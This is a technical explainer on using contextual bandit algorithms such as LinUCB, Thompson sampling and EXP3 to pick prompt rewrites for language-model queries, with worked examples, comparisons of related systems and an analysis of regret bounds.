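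Embeddings can also replace the hand-made features as the context. Bouneffouf and Feraud argue that hand-made features limit a bandit algorithm to what its designers thought of, while an embedding can capture much more of the query's meaning. An embedding might show that a question is about chemistry, which none of the 17 tags records. However, embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a linear algorithm with 1,050 queries could have more weights to learn than queries. It would then have to compress the embedding or restrict the weights. Hand-made tags need less data, and an operator can see from the weights which features favour which rewrite.

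Not every feature helps the algorithm choose between rewrites. In QueryBandits, answerable questions tend to get higher rewards by nearly the same amount whichever rewrite the algorithm uses, so answerability mostly separates easy questions from hard ones.

Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithms are limited by treating the features as independent. Suppose Expand helps with specialist questions only if they also contain a date. An algorithm that adds up one weight for each feature can't represent this rule. Adding a feature for each of the 136 pairs would solve the problem, but the algorithm would need far more data to learn their weights.

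### Keeping the original query as an option

In its main experiments, QueryBandits has no arm that leaves the query unchanged. Cho and colleagues included one only in tests on the original benchmark questions, where the contextual algorithms soon came to favour it. They attribute this to the model having memorised the benchmarks. Whether or not that is right, there is a general reason to include this arm. Regret is measured only against the available arms, so without it, low regret doesn't show that rewriting a query is better than leaving it unchanged.

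When the reward is correctness and the benchmark is the best fixed arm, the selector's accuracy is that arm's accuracy minus the average regret. If the unchanged query is one of the arms, the best fixed arm is at least as accurate as the no-rewrite baseline, so

selector accuracy ≥ baseline accuracy − R(T)/T.

If one arm leaves the query unchanged, low regret guarantees that the selector does little harm compared with never rewriting. Without that arm, low regret doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the model gets 80% of unchanged queries right and 77% right with the best rewrite. A selector that always uses this rewrite has zero regret but makes three more errors per 100 queries than using no selector.

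The algorithm has to use some queries to learn about the extra arm, and if it settles on that arm, it learns little more about the rewrites. These drawbacks are modest because an unchanged query needs no call to the rewriter. The extra arm also doesn't protect users during exploration, when the algorithm still tries rewrites that turn out to be bad. A more cautious design would default to the unchanged query and use a rewrite only when the evidence favours it.

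### Rewrites that change the question

A rewriter told to preserve a question's meaning may still change it. Suppose a user asks who was president when the wall fell, meaning the president of West Germany. Disambiguate might change this to "Who was president of the United States when the Berlin Wall fell?" The model would then answer George H. W. Bush, which is correct for the rewritten question but wrong for the user's.

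Cho and colleagues suggest that Disambiguate may pick the wrong sense of a word with several meanings, Simplify may remove a superlative that the question depends on, and Expand may add only noise to a query that is already too vague. These explanations are hypotheses, because they come from interpreting the weights that the algorithms had learned rather than from counting actual errors.

An operator can check a rewritten query for some changes in meaning before it reaches the answering model. A simple program can test whether every number and name in the original is still there, and a second language model can judge whether the two versions have the same meaning. If a rewrite fails, the system can send the original query. The Expand rewrite in the integer-counting example would pass the number check because it kept the 6, but the second model should flag it because "between" doesn't imply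 "starting from 6".

The scoring should also take the original question into account. If an LLM judge is given only the rewritten query and the answer, it can give full marks to a correct answer to the wrong question, and the algorithm will learn to choose that rewrite more often. QueryBandits avoids the simplest version of this problem by comparing answers with a reference answer to the benchmark question. It can still reward a rewrite that resolves an ambiguity in whichever way matches the reference answer.

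### Rewriting for search

When a system looks up documents or products, rewriting the query changes what it finds. Depending on the rewrite, the results can add missing facts to the prompt or fill it with irrelevant material.

Online shops face a simple form of this problem. Their search engines rely on past clicks and purchases, so they work well for common queries but poorly for rare ones. In *Online Bayesian Learning for E-Commerce Query Reformulation*, Hiranandani, Katariya and colleagues replace a rare query with a common one that should lead to the same purchase. The rare query is the context, each common query is an arm, and the intended reward is 1 if the customer clicks on or buys something. Their data contained 6.2 million common queries, too many to try one by one, so the algorithm learns how to match the embeddings of rare queries to those of common ones.

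The main difficulty is preserving what the customer wants. For "auto shade, land rover discovery", the first suggestion was "las vegas sail boat" before the bandit algorithm adjusted the matching, and "dodgers sunshade for cars" afterwards. The new query finds the right kind of product, but it adds a baseball team and loses the model of the car. This may be because Hiranandani and colleagues used, in place of real clicks, a reward that depended on whether a classifier put both queries in the same product category. Such a reward can't distinguish a plain sunshade from one with a team's logo.

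Complex questions often require several searches. *Query Decomposition for RAG*, by Petcu, Murray and colleagues, studies this case in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds retrieved documents to a prompt. A model splits each request into sub-queries, 16 of them in one of the datasets, and a search engine ranks ten documents for each. Every sub-query is an arm, and choosing it means taking the next document from its list. The reward depends on whether that document is relevant to the whole request. The bandit problem starts again with each request, whereas QueryBandits carries what it has learned from one query to another.

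Petcu and colleagues report that Thompson sampling led to a 35% gain in precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant, and to better written reports. This gain relies on human relevance judgments, which would not exist for a new request. Their most successful rewards also average the relevance of the next few documents on the list, including some that the algorithm has not yet selected. In live use, a language model or the search engine's own scores would have to supply these judgments, and any errors would misdirect the search.

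Retrieval also offers some protection against rewrites that change the meaning of a question. The system can search with the rewritten query, then give the answering model the results along with the user's original words. A bad rewrite may still bring back useless documents, but the model can compare them with what the user asked.

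## How the learning algorithms choose a rewrite

Once the operator has fixed the rewrites and the context, an algorithm uses past rewards to choose a rewrite for the next query. It must estimate how well each rewrite will do, and also keep trying rewrites whose estimates are still unreliable. QueryBandits includes versions of LinUCB, Thompson sampling and EXP3, which handle the second task in different ways.

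### LinUCB

LinUCB extends the upper confidence bound method to problems with contexts. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced it to pick news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. It assumes that the expected reward of a rewrite is a weighted sum of the query's features,

expected reward = x·θ = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … ,

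where x lists the features and θ lists the weights. Each rewrite has its own weights, and the algorithm estimates them only from queries on which it used that rewrite.

The estimation method is ridge regression. It finds the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors plus the sum of the squared weights. The second part pulls the weights towards zero, which keeps them reasonable when there are few data. For each rewrite, the algorithm stores a matrix A, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector b, which starts at zero. After a query with features x and reward r, it updates the rewrite it used and leaves the others alone:

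A ← A + xxᵀ and b ← b + r·x.

The estimated weights are θ = A⁻¹b. For the next query, the algorithm gives every rewrite the score

x·θ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

and uses the one with the highest score. The square root is the width, which measures uncertainty. It is large when the algorithm has rarely used the rewrite on similar queries, and it shrinks with experience. The operator sets α, which controls how much uncertainty counts.

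In an example with α = 1, the context x has two entries. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 if the query contains a technical term and 0 otherwise. The algorithm has used Expand on two queries with a technical term, with rewards of 1 and 0. It has used Simplify once, on a query without a technical term, with a reward of 1. The new query contains a technical term, so x = (1, 1).

| Rewrite | Rows of A | b | θ | Estimate | Width | Score |
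|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | (3, 2) and (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Simplify | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.72 |

LinUCB picks Simplify. Simplify's estimate is slightly higher, but most of its lead comes from the width, because the algorithm has never tried Simplify on a query with a technical term. Both scores are above 1, although no reward can be, because they are optimistic figures for ranking the rewrites rather than predictions of reward.

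If Simplify now earns a reward of 0, its estimate for such queries falls to 0.20 and its width to 0.77. Its score is then 0.97, so the algorithm chooses Expand for the next query of this kind. If Simplify earns a reward of 1, its score is 1.57 and the algorithm chooses it again. Either result gives the algorithm more information about a rewrite it had little data on. With α above about 1.4, the algorithm would choose Simplify again even after a reward of 0.

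Li and colleagues show that, if the rewards are independent given the features, setting α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2) puts the true expected reward within α widths of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, α is about 2.4. They add that the formula's value may be too cautious and that tuning α can earn more reward. The example uses α = 1, a common practical choice, but the formula gives no confidence level for it. QueryBandits also includes a variant, LinUCB+KL, whose bonus rises slowly with the total number of queries and falls as the algorithm uses the rewrite more often.

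### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling can use the same A and b, but it replaces the bonus with a random draw. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data, and updates it after each reward to get a posterior. In the version that Agrawal and Goyal (2012) analyse in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean A⁻¹b and covariance v²A⁻¹, where v sets the amount of exploration. With separate weights for each rewrite, the algorithm handles a query in three steps:

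1. It draws one random set of weights for each rewrite from that rewrite's posterior.
2. It multiplies each set by the query's features to get a predicted reward.
3. It uses the rewrite with the highest prediction, then updates that rewrite's A and b.

As a result, the algorithm picks each rewrite with exactly the probability that it is the best one according to the posterior.

In the example with v = 1, each rewrite's prediction comes from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are the estimate and width from the table. These are 0.40 and 0.63 for Expand, and 0.50 and 1.22 for Simplify. Suppose the draw for Expand is (0.5, 0.4) and the draw for Simplify is (0.6, −0.3). The predictions are then 0.9 and 0.3, so the algorithm uses Expand, although LinUCB would have used Simplify. Over many repetitions, the algorithm would choose Simplify about 53% of the time. If Simplify were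 used on this query and failed, that share would fall to about 42%.

A rewrite with little data has a wide posterior, so its draw is sometimes high enough for the algorithm to try it again. As data accumulate, the posteriors narrow and the algorithm explores less. If the estimates for two rewrites were 0.70 and 0.60, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, the weaker rewrite would get the higher draw less than 1% of the time.

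Theory is a poor guide to choosing v. The value in Agrawal and Goyal's proof grows with the number of weights and exceeds 40 for a problem the size of QueryBandits. Draws that wide would hide any difference between the rewrites for a long time. An experiment described below, on choosing among language models, used 0.3, at which Simplify would be chosen in about 60% of the draws in the example. Chapelle and Li's *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* found in simulations that narrowing the posterior often lowered the average regret but made a few runs go very badly.

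Without context, and with rewards of 0 or 1, the procedure is even simpler. The algorithm counts each rewrite's successes S and failures F, draws a success rate for it from a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, and chooses the rewrite with the highest draw. If Expand had one success and one failure, and Simplify had one success and no failures, Simplify would have the higher draw 70% of the time.

### EXP3 and importance weighting

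LinUCB and Thompson sampling both assume a stable relationship between features and rewards. EXP3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) present in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, makes no statistical assumption about rewards and requires only that they lie in a known range. An adversary could even have set them in advance. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains that useful guarantees against an adversary require a randomised algorithm, because an adversary that could predict the algorithm's next choice could give that arm zero reward.

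The basic version ignores context. Each of the K rewrites has a weight w, which starts at 1, and the algorithm picks rewrite i with probability

p_i = (1 − γ)·w_i / Σw + γ/K.

The first term favours rewrites with large weights. The second gives every rewrite a minimum probability, so that a few poor early rewards can't shut out a good one. After receiving a reward r, the algorithm divides it by the probability of the rewrite it chose, which gives r̂ = r/p_i, and updates that rewrite's weight:

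w_i ← w_i·exp(γ·r̂/K).

The other rewrites each have an estimated reward of 0 for that round, so their weights stay the same. With five rewrites and γ = 0.1, each starts with a probability of 20%. If the algorithm picks Expand and receives a reward of 1, the estimated reward is 1/0.2 = 5 and Expand's weight rises to exp(0.1), or about 1.105. The probability of Expand rises to 21.5%, and the probability of each other rewrite falls to 19.6%.

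Dividing each reward by the probability of choosing that rewrite, called importance weighting, corrects for how often the algorithm uses each one. Suppose the algorithm uses Paraphrase with probability 0.8 and Expand with probability 0.2 over 100 queries, and their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.8. The expected total reward is 80 × 0.5 = 40 for Paraphrase and 20 × 0.8 = 16 for Expand, so the raw totals favour the worse rewrite. Dividing by the probabilities gives 40/0.8 = 50 and 16/0.2 = 80, the expected totals if each rewrite had been used on all 100 queries.

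The same holds in every single round. Let r_i be the reward that rewrite i would earn on this query. The estimate is r_i/p_i with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is

p_i·(r_i/p_i) + (1 − p_i)·0 = r_i.

The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as p_i is above zero, but it is noisy. A rewrite with a reward of 1 and a 2% chance of being chosen gets an estimate of 50 in one of every 50 queries, on average, and 0 in the rest. The minimum probability limits this noise, since no estimate can exceed K/γ.

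A newer version, in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), drops the minimum probability and uses losses instead of rewards (for rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is 1 minus the reward). A loss lowers the weight of the rewrite that the algorithm used, which raises the probability of the others. This makes the algorithm explore when its most probable rewrite fails.

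EXP3 learns slowly. For five rewrites and 3,000 queries, the setting Auer and colleagues recommend is γ ≈ 0.04. If one rewrite succeeds 70% of the time and the other four 60%, the best rewrite's weight after all 3,000 queries will typically be about 11 times each of the others', and the algorithm will still be choosing the weaker rewrites for more than a quarter of queries.

### ε-greedy and follow-the-perturbed-leader

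The ε-greedy method picks a rewrite at random with probability ε and otherwise uses the one with the highest estimate. Li and colleagues call this exploration "unguided" because it is as likely to try a rewrite that has failed hundreds of times as one it has barely tested. In QueryBandits, ε is fixed at 0.10 and the estimates come from the same kind of ridge regression as in LinUCB, so the two methods differ mainly in how they explore. With five rewrites, 8% of queries go to a rewrite other than the one with the highest estimate, however much the algorithm has learned. Lowering ε over time reduces this waste.

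Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random noise to each rewrite's total reward and uses the rewrite with the highest result. While the totals are close, the noise can put a trailing rewrite ahead, and this exploration fades as the totals move apart. When the algorithm sees only the rewards of the rewrites it chose, the totals need importance weighting for the same reason as in EXP3. That weighting uses the probability of each choice, but many kinds of noise give no simple formula for it. *Importance Weighting Without Importance Weights* (Neu and Bartók, 2015) solves this with geometric resampling. After choosing a rewrite, the algorithm repeats the random draw until the same rewrite comes up again. If the rewrite's probability is p, this takes 1/p draws on average, so multiplying the reward by the number of draws gives an unbiased estimate. The extra draws need no calls to the language model.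 *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* (2026) still describes this as a standard procedure.

The version in QueryBandits omits the correction. As Cho and colleagues describe it, the algorithm adds each raw reward to the chosen rewrite's total. A rewrite used 100 times with an average reward of 0.6 has a total of 60, while one used ten times with an average of 0.9 has a total of 9. The algorithm can therefore keep choosing whichever rewrite it happened to use most at the start. QueryBandits could have included the correction because its noise follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the choice probabilities do have a simple formula, the same exponential weights as in EXP3.

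### When the assumptions fail

LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling need the linear formula to be roughly right and its weights to stay the same over time, but the mix of queries can change. Agrawal and Goyal allow an adversary to choose the contexts in their analysis, so a sudden rush of chemistry questions does no harm if each rewrite still works as well as before on queries with the same features. The rewards don't have to follow a normal distribution either. Agrawal and Goyal use one only to design the algorithm, and their results also cover rewards of 0 or 1.

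The problem is more serious if the provider replaces the answering model. The old weights may then be wrong, but the widths will still be small and thousands of old rewards will outweigh the new ones. EXP3 doesn't assume fixed rewards, but it doesn't necessarily adapt quickly, because its weights also accumulate over the whole run. Its standard benchmark is the single rewrite that does best over that run. If Paraphrase is best for the first 2,000 queries and Simplify for the next 1,000, EXP3 can match this benchmark while continuing to favour Paraphrase. Auer and colleagues also analyse a variant whose benchmark can switch rewrites a limited number of times.

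Delayed rewards cause a different problem. A program can score an answer in seconds, but human reviewers may return a day's scores at once. Until they do, LinUCB's own scores for the rewrites don't change, so it gives every query with the same features the same rewrite. In the earlier example, LinUCB would send every query with a technical term to Simplify, while Thompson sampling would split those queries almost evenly between the two rewrites.

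Chapelle and Li measured the effect in a simulation with ten arms and a million rounds, using a version of UCB that does not use context. The table shows regret when rewards arrived in batches of different sizes.

| Rounds between updates | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 |

A delay of 32 rounds hardly affected Thompson sampling, but a delay of 1,000 rounds made its regret more than six times as high. Random choice reduces the effect of delay but does not eliminate it.

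*Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2018) adapts LinUCB by adjusting both the estimates and the confidence intervals for missing rewards. A simpler remedy is to shrink the confidence interval's width as soon as the algorithm uses a rewrite, and update the estimate when the reward arrives. This is possible because the width depends on the features and not on the reward. In the example, Simplify's score would fall from 1.72 to 1.27, 1.11 and 1.02 as it received three queries, and the fourth query would go to Expand.

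Random errors in the reward slow every algorithm. If a judge reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, a 10-point gap between two rewrites looks like an 8-point gap, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many queries. Ridge regression averages such errors out, whereas EXP3 magnifies them when it divides by a small probability. None of these algorithms can correct for a judge that consistently favours one rewrite's answers.

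Operators sometimes have predicted rewards for the arms they did not use, for example from a model trained on old logs. Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) study this case for choosing among language models in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*. Mixing predicted rewards with real ones speeds up learning if the predictions are accurate, but large errors can cancel the benefit. Their more cautious design runs one learner on real rewards only and another on both, and shifts towards whichever does better. The same approach could work for choosing prompt rewrites.

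### Different rewrites for different queries

With context, one set of learned weights can give different rewrites the highest prediction for different queries. The earlier example of a rewrite that defines terms and another that simplifies fits the linear formula exactly, with weights of (0.5, 0.3) for defining terms and (0.7, −0.2) for simplifying. For queries with a technical term, where x = (1, 1), the predictions are 0.8 for defining terms and 0.5 for simplifying. For other queries, where x = (1, 0), they are 0.5 and 0.7. The ranking changes because a technical term raises the prediction for defining terms and lowers it for simplifying. Basic EXP3 learns only from each rewrite's overall results, so it gradually moves towards defining terms for every query. Linear EXP3, the contextual version in QueryBandits, can vary its choice by query because it computes each rewrite's probability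 from a weighted sum of the features.

In tests on logged data from Yahoo's front page, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit algorithm that didn't use context.

The constant first entry in these examples lets a rewrite have a baseline success rate that doesn't depend on any feature. Chapelle and Li add such an entry in their news experiments. The QueryBandits context, as Cho and colleagues describe it, contains only the 17 tags, so for a query with no tags, LinUCB gives every rewrite an estimate and a width of zero and learns nothing from the reward. Adding a constant entry avoids this and requires one extra weight per rewrite.

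An algorithm that responds to context may also respond to irrelevant differences. In *OrcaRouter*, Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a LinUCB system that chooses which of ten language models should answer a request. When they paraphrased the requests, the system switched models 16.7% of the time, mostly because the top two scores were close. Settling near-ties in favour of the model with the better overall average reduced switching to 2.4%, but lowered the system's combined score for accuracy and cost by 0.86 points on a 100-point scale.

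### Five rewrites and a few thousand queries

Bao and colleagues also compared ways of exploring at roughly this scale. They trained each algorithm on 5,000 prompts, revealing only the chosen model's reward, and tested the resulting policies on 8,400 others. Plain LinUCB scored 69.8 and Thompson sampling 70.0. Adding ε-greedy exploration to LinUCB, or making it try every model a minimum number of times first, raised its score to 70.7. Always using the best single model scored 70.3. These differences are small, and scores for the first two methods varied by about 0.4 between runs.

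The weak gains from context are unsurprising, because the system had 424 features and ten models, which meant learning 4,240 weights with little more than one reward per weight. The linear algorithms in QueryBandits have only 85 weights, so 3,000 queries would provide about 35 rewards for each. That would give a contextual algorithm a much better chance of learning useful differences, if they exist.

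Thompson sampling is a sensible default for a selector of this size, especially when scores arrive in batches. LinUCB is a good alternative when scores arrive immediately and the operator wants to reproduce every decision, since the same history and query produce the same choice unless rewrites tie. Both store the same matrices, so switching between them takes little work. EXP3 learns more slowly and is worth using mainly when rewards may shift unpredictably or someone may be manipulating them.

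ε-greedy is simple, and it gives every choice a known probability, which helps an operator who later wants to evaluate a different policy from the logs. With ε = 0.10, it sends about 240 of 3,000 queries to rewrites other than the favourite, and gets about 24 fewer answers right if those rewrites are 10 percentage points less accurate. Its random exploration may also add little. In Chapelle and Li's advertising simulation, ε-greedy did no better than always choosing the ad with the highest estimate. They suggest that the greedy algorithm already tried different ads because the contexts varied.

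Any of these algorithms will choose poorly at first. Bao and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring every model on a set of prompts before launch and fitting the initial weights to the results. For rewriting, an operator could test five rewrites on the same 200 questions with known answers, which would require 1,000 model answers. Each rewrite would then have 200 rewards before the algorithm experiments on any user.

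## What a regret bound promises and what it assumes

A regret bound guarantees that an algorithm's regret will stay below a stated amount on every problem that meets certain conditions. Researchers have proved such bounds for standard versions of UCB, EXP3, LinUCB and Thompson sampling. How useful a bound is in practice depends on its benchmark, its size after a realistic number of queries, and whether its conditions hold. The examples below set aside errors in the reward and assume it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so each unit of regret is one lost correct answer.

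### Three benchmarks

In an earlier example, half of all queries contained a technical term. Defining terms in every query gave 65% correct answers, simplifying every query gave 60%, and choosing between the two rewrites based on whether the query contained a technical term gave 75%. If the two rewrites succeed or fail independently on queries with the same features, at least one of them works for 90% of the queries with a technical term and 85% of the others, so the per-query oracle scores 87.5%. The table shows the regret of a selector that gets 72% of answers right.

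| Benchmark | Its accuracy | Selector's regret over 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed arm | 65% | −70 |
| Best policy using the technical-term feature | 75% | 30 |
| Per-query oracle | 87.5% | 155 |

The selector beats the first benchmark, nearly matches the second and falls far short of the third, so readers can't tell which of these results a regret figure describes unless they know the benchmark.

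The standard theorems cover the first two benchmarks but not the oracle. Suppose two rewrites each lead to a correct answer on 70% of queries, independently of each other, and nothing in the context shows which one will work. The best fixed arm scores 0.70, and so does every policy. The oracle fails only when both rewrites fail, which happens on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of queries, so it scores 0.91. Every policy therefore averages 0.21 fewer correct answers per query than the oracle, and learning cannot reduce this gap. The loss is about 220 correct answers over 1,050 queries and 21,000 over 100,000.

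Auer and colleagues make the same point for rewards that an adversary sets in advance. The oracle plays the best sequence of arms, and no algorithm can keep its regret small against every possible sequence. They therefore prove their main results for what they call weak regret, which compares the algorithm with the best single arm.

Theorems about contextual bandits use a stronger benchmark, but one still weaker than the oracle. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of LinUCB that chooses among language models during a conversation. The benchmark at each step is the model with the highest expected reward in the current context. In the two-rewrite example, this benchmark scores 0.70, the higher of the two expected rewards. The oracle instead chooses after seeing how each rewrite turns out.

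Cho and colleagues measure regret in QueryBandits against the per-query oracle. This regret can keep growing at a steady rate even after the algorithm has learned the best policy available. A theorem showing that LinUCB's average regret tends to zero doesn't apply to regret measured this way.

### The price of a better benchmark

An operator can set a benchmark that is stronger than the best fixed arm but weaker than the oracle by listing the policies to compare the algorithm against. Auer and colleagues present EXP4, a variant of EXP3, for this purpose. For every query, each of the N policies on the list recommends an arm or assigns probabilities to the arms, and EXP4 learns how much weight to give each policy. Its regret against the best policy on the list is at most about 2.62√(TK ln N) for T queries and K arms, provided that the list includes the policy of picking an arm at random.

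The strategies could be rules of the form "if the query has this tag, use one rewrite; otherwise use another". With five rewrites and the 17 QueryBandits tags, there are 340 such rules, plus five that always use the same rewrite. Adding the random strategy makes N = 346. The bound is then about 459 for 1,050 queries and 4,480 for 100,000. Both are only about twice EXP3's bounds against the best fixed arm, because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm.

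The regret bound is much larger when the pool includes every possible policy. The 17 tags can occur in 131,072 combinations, and a policy may assign any of the five rewrites to each one. The bound for this pool doesn't fall below one lost answer per query until about 7.2 million queries. Since a selector can't lose more than one answer per query, the bound guarantees nothing before then. With a few thousand queries, a selector might compete with simple rules, but it can't be expected to match the best policy that uses all the tags.

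### EXP3 and UCB in numbers

For EXP3, Auer and colleagues prove that expected regret against the best fixed arm is at most

(e − 1)·γ·G + (K ln K)/γ,

where G is the best arm's total reward and γ is the share of exploration. The first term grows with γ, because exploration sends more queries to bad arms. The second term shrinks, because a larger γ lets the algorithm learn faster. Since G is at most T, an operator who knows the number of queries can choose γ to make the two terms equal in the worst case. The bound then becomes

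2√(e − 1)·√(TK ln K) ≈ 2.62√(TK ln K).

With five rewrites and 1,050 queries, the best γ is about 0.067. Each of the bound's two terms is then about 120, for a total of about 241, or 0.23 per query. If the best rewrite is right 75% of the time, EXP3's guaranteed accuracy is about 52%. For 100,000 queries, the bound is about 2,350, or 0.024 per query, and the guaranteed accuracy rises to about 72.6%. Guaranteeing accuracy within one percentage point of the best rewrite's takes about 553,000 queries.

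UCB has a different kind of bound. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, study a version called UCB1, which adds √(2 ln t / n) to the average reward of an arm used n times in t rounds. They prove that its expected regret after T rounds is at most

8·Σ (ln T)/Δ_i + (1 + π²/3)·Σ Δ_i,

where Δ_i is the gap between the mean reward of arm i and that of the best arm, and both sums run over the arms that are not the best. The logarithm of T grows much more slowly than its square root, so this bound eventually becomes smaller than EXP3's. But it depends on the gaps, which the operator doesn't know in advance. The proof shows why small gaps make the bound large. UCB1 may need about 8 ln T/Δ² tries to recognise that an arm is worse, and each try costs Δ.

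The table compares the two bounds when one rewrite is right 70% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. It also gives the expected regret of picking a rewrite at random for every query.

| Queries | Random choice | EXP3 bound | UCB1 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 84 | 241 | 2,228 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 744 | 2,949 |
| 100,000 | 8,000 | 2,352 | 3,686 |
| 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 7,437 | 4,423 |

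At 1,050 queries, about the length of one QueryBandits run, both guarantees are worse than choosing at random, and UCB1's bound is more than twice the number of queries. At a million queries, both guarantees are far better than random choice, and UCB1's is the stronger one.

An algorithm with a weak guarantee can still perform well, because the guarantee is an upper limit for the worst problem that meets the conditions, and the proofs use approximations that raise the limit further. Auer and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some problem, provided that T is at least K. For five rewrites and 1,050 queries, this is 3.6. Together, the two theorems show only that EXP3's true worst case is between 3.6 and 241.

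An algorithm with a proven regret bound may perform worse in practice than one without. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer tested a version of UCB1 that adjusts its bonus to the observed variation in each arm's rewards. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. Over a few thousand queries, an operator learns more from a well-designed test than from a regret bound.

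### Expected regret and a single run

The EXP3 and UCB1 bounds limit expected regret, an average over many imagined runs. An operator usually has only one run, which may have higher regret than average. This risk is considerable for EXP3 because importance weighting makes its estimates noisy. Auer and colleagues calculate that its regret in a single run might be as large as about T^(3/4), even though its expected regret grows only with the square root of T.

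They therefore designed a variant, EXP3.P, that adds a bonus for uncertainty to its estimates. Its regret bound holds with any probability below 1 that the operator chooses. For five rewrites, 100,000 queries and 95% confidence, the bound is about 16,100, or 0.16 per query. The bound on EXP3's expected regret is much tighter, at 0.024 per query, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular run will stay within it.

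A bound on total regret also doesn't determine when the losses occur. If a selector loses 200 correct answers in its first 2,000 queries and none in the next 98,000, its average regret is 0.002 per query overall, but 0.1 per query for the users who sent the first 2,000.

### Bounds for linear algorithms

Bounds for linear algorithms are harder to turn into numbers because researchers often leave out constants and logarithmic factors. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) gives the order of regret as d√T for LinUCB, the closely related OFUL, and Thompson sampling, where d is the number of features. When each rewrite has its own weights, every combination of feature and rewrite counts as a feature, so d is 85 for QueryBandits.

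For 1,050 queries, d√T is about 2,750, which is more than the number of queries. It falls below T only after 7,225 queries, and including the omitted logarithmic factors would raise that threshold. So the theory gives no useful guarantee for the linear algorithms over 1,050 queries, even if all its assumptions hold.

Poon and colleagues explicitly assume that the weights and contexts have limited size, that the random errors are rarely extreme, and that expected feedback is a linear function of the context. With K models, d features, T conversations and up to H steps in each, their bound grows with √(KdTH), multiplied by a logarithm and by the size limits. Rewriting single questions corresponds to H = 1, so with K = 5 rewrites, d = 17 tags and T = 1,050 queries, the square root is about 299. At 95% confidence, the logarithm multiplies this by more than 11, so this bound is also too large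 to be useful unless the omitted constant is very small.

The size limit is easy to meet, and rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy the condition on random errors, but linearity is harder to meet. Poon and colleagues receive yes-or-no feedback from users and assume a linear relationship "for analytical simplicity". With rewriting, too, a linear formula can be at best an approximation. If each of several tags raises the predicted success rate by 20 percentage points, a query with enough of them gets a prediction above 100%.

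### When rewards are not linear

Suppose each query may contain a date, a specialist topic, both or neither, and these four kinds are equally common. Expand leads to a correct answer 80% of the time if the query has both features or neither, but 40% if it has only one. Simplify leads to a correct answer 65% of the time on every kind.

The best policy uses Expand when both features are present or both are absent, and Simplify otherwise, and it gets 72.5% of queries right. A linear formula cannot represent this pattern. When fitted to equal numbers of all four kinds of query, it gives both features a weight of zero and predicts 60% accuracy for Expand on every query. An algorithm that relies on this fit always uses Simplify and gets 65% right. That is 75 fewer correct answers per 1,000 queries than the best policy, and more data of the same kind would only shrink the algorithm's uncertainty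 around the wrong estimates.

Researchers call this problem misspecification. According to *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), earlier work achieved regret of the order

d√T + ε√d·T,

again without logarithmic factors, where ε is the largest error of the best linear formula. The first term is the usual cost of learning, and its share per query shrinks over time. The second grows in proportion to T. With 85 weights and a formula that is off by at most two percentage points, ε√d is 0.02 × 9.2, or about 0.18. Even if learning cost nothing, the guarantee would allow a loss of roughly 18 correct answers per 100 queries for as long as the selector ran. Actual losses may be much smaller, but the bound no longer shows that average regret tends to zero.

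Ghosh and colleagues prove that this weakness is not specific to one algorithm. They show that any algorithm with regret of order d√T on every linear problem must have regret proportional to T on some problem where just one arm breaks the linear pattern. The argument has four steps:

1. Take a linear problem with about √T arms. An algorithm with low regret can use the inferior arms only about √T times in total.
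2. At least one inferior arm therefore gets only a handful of tries, however long the run.
3. Now change the problem by raising this arm's reward until it is the best.
4. The algorithm still tries the arm so rarely that it is unlikely to notice the change. It goes on using the others and loses a fixed amount on nearly every round.

The algorithm achieves low regret on linear problems by inferring the value of one arm from results with others, but the same inference leads it to ignore an exception. This proof doesn't carry over directly to QueryBandits, which has only five arms and learns each one's weights separately, so a bad result with Paraphrase can't make it underrate Expand. But QueryBandits still generalises from some queries to others that share a tag, which causes the error in the example with dates and specialist topics.

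Ghosh and colleagues propose testing for linearity first. Their algorithm samples some arms and checks whether a linear formula predicts the reward of another. It then runs OFUL if the formula does, or ordinary UCB without features if it doesn't. Its regret is of order d√T if the rewards are linear, and of order √(NT) for N arms if many of them depart clearly from the linear pattern. The method fails if only one or two arms are exceptions, because the test may not sample them.

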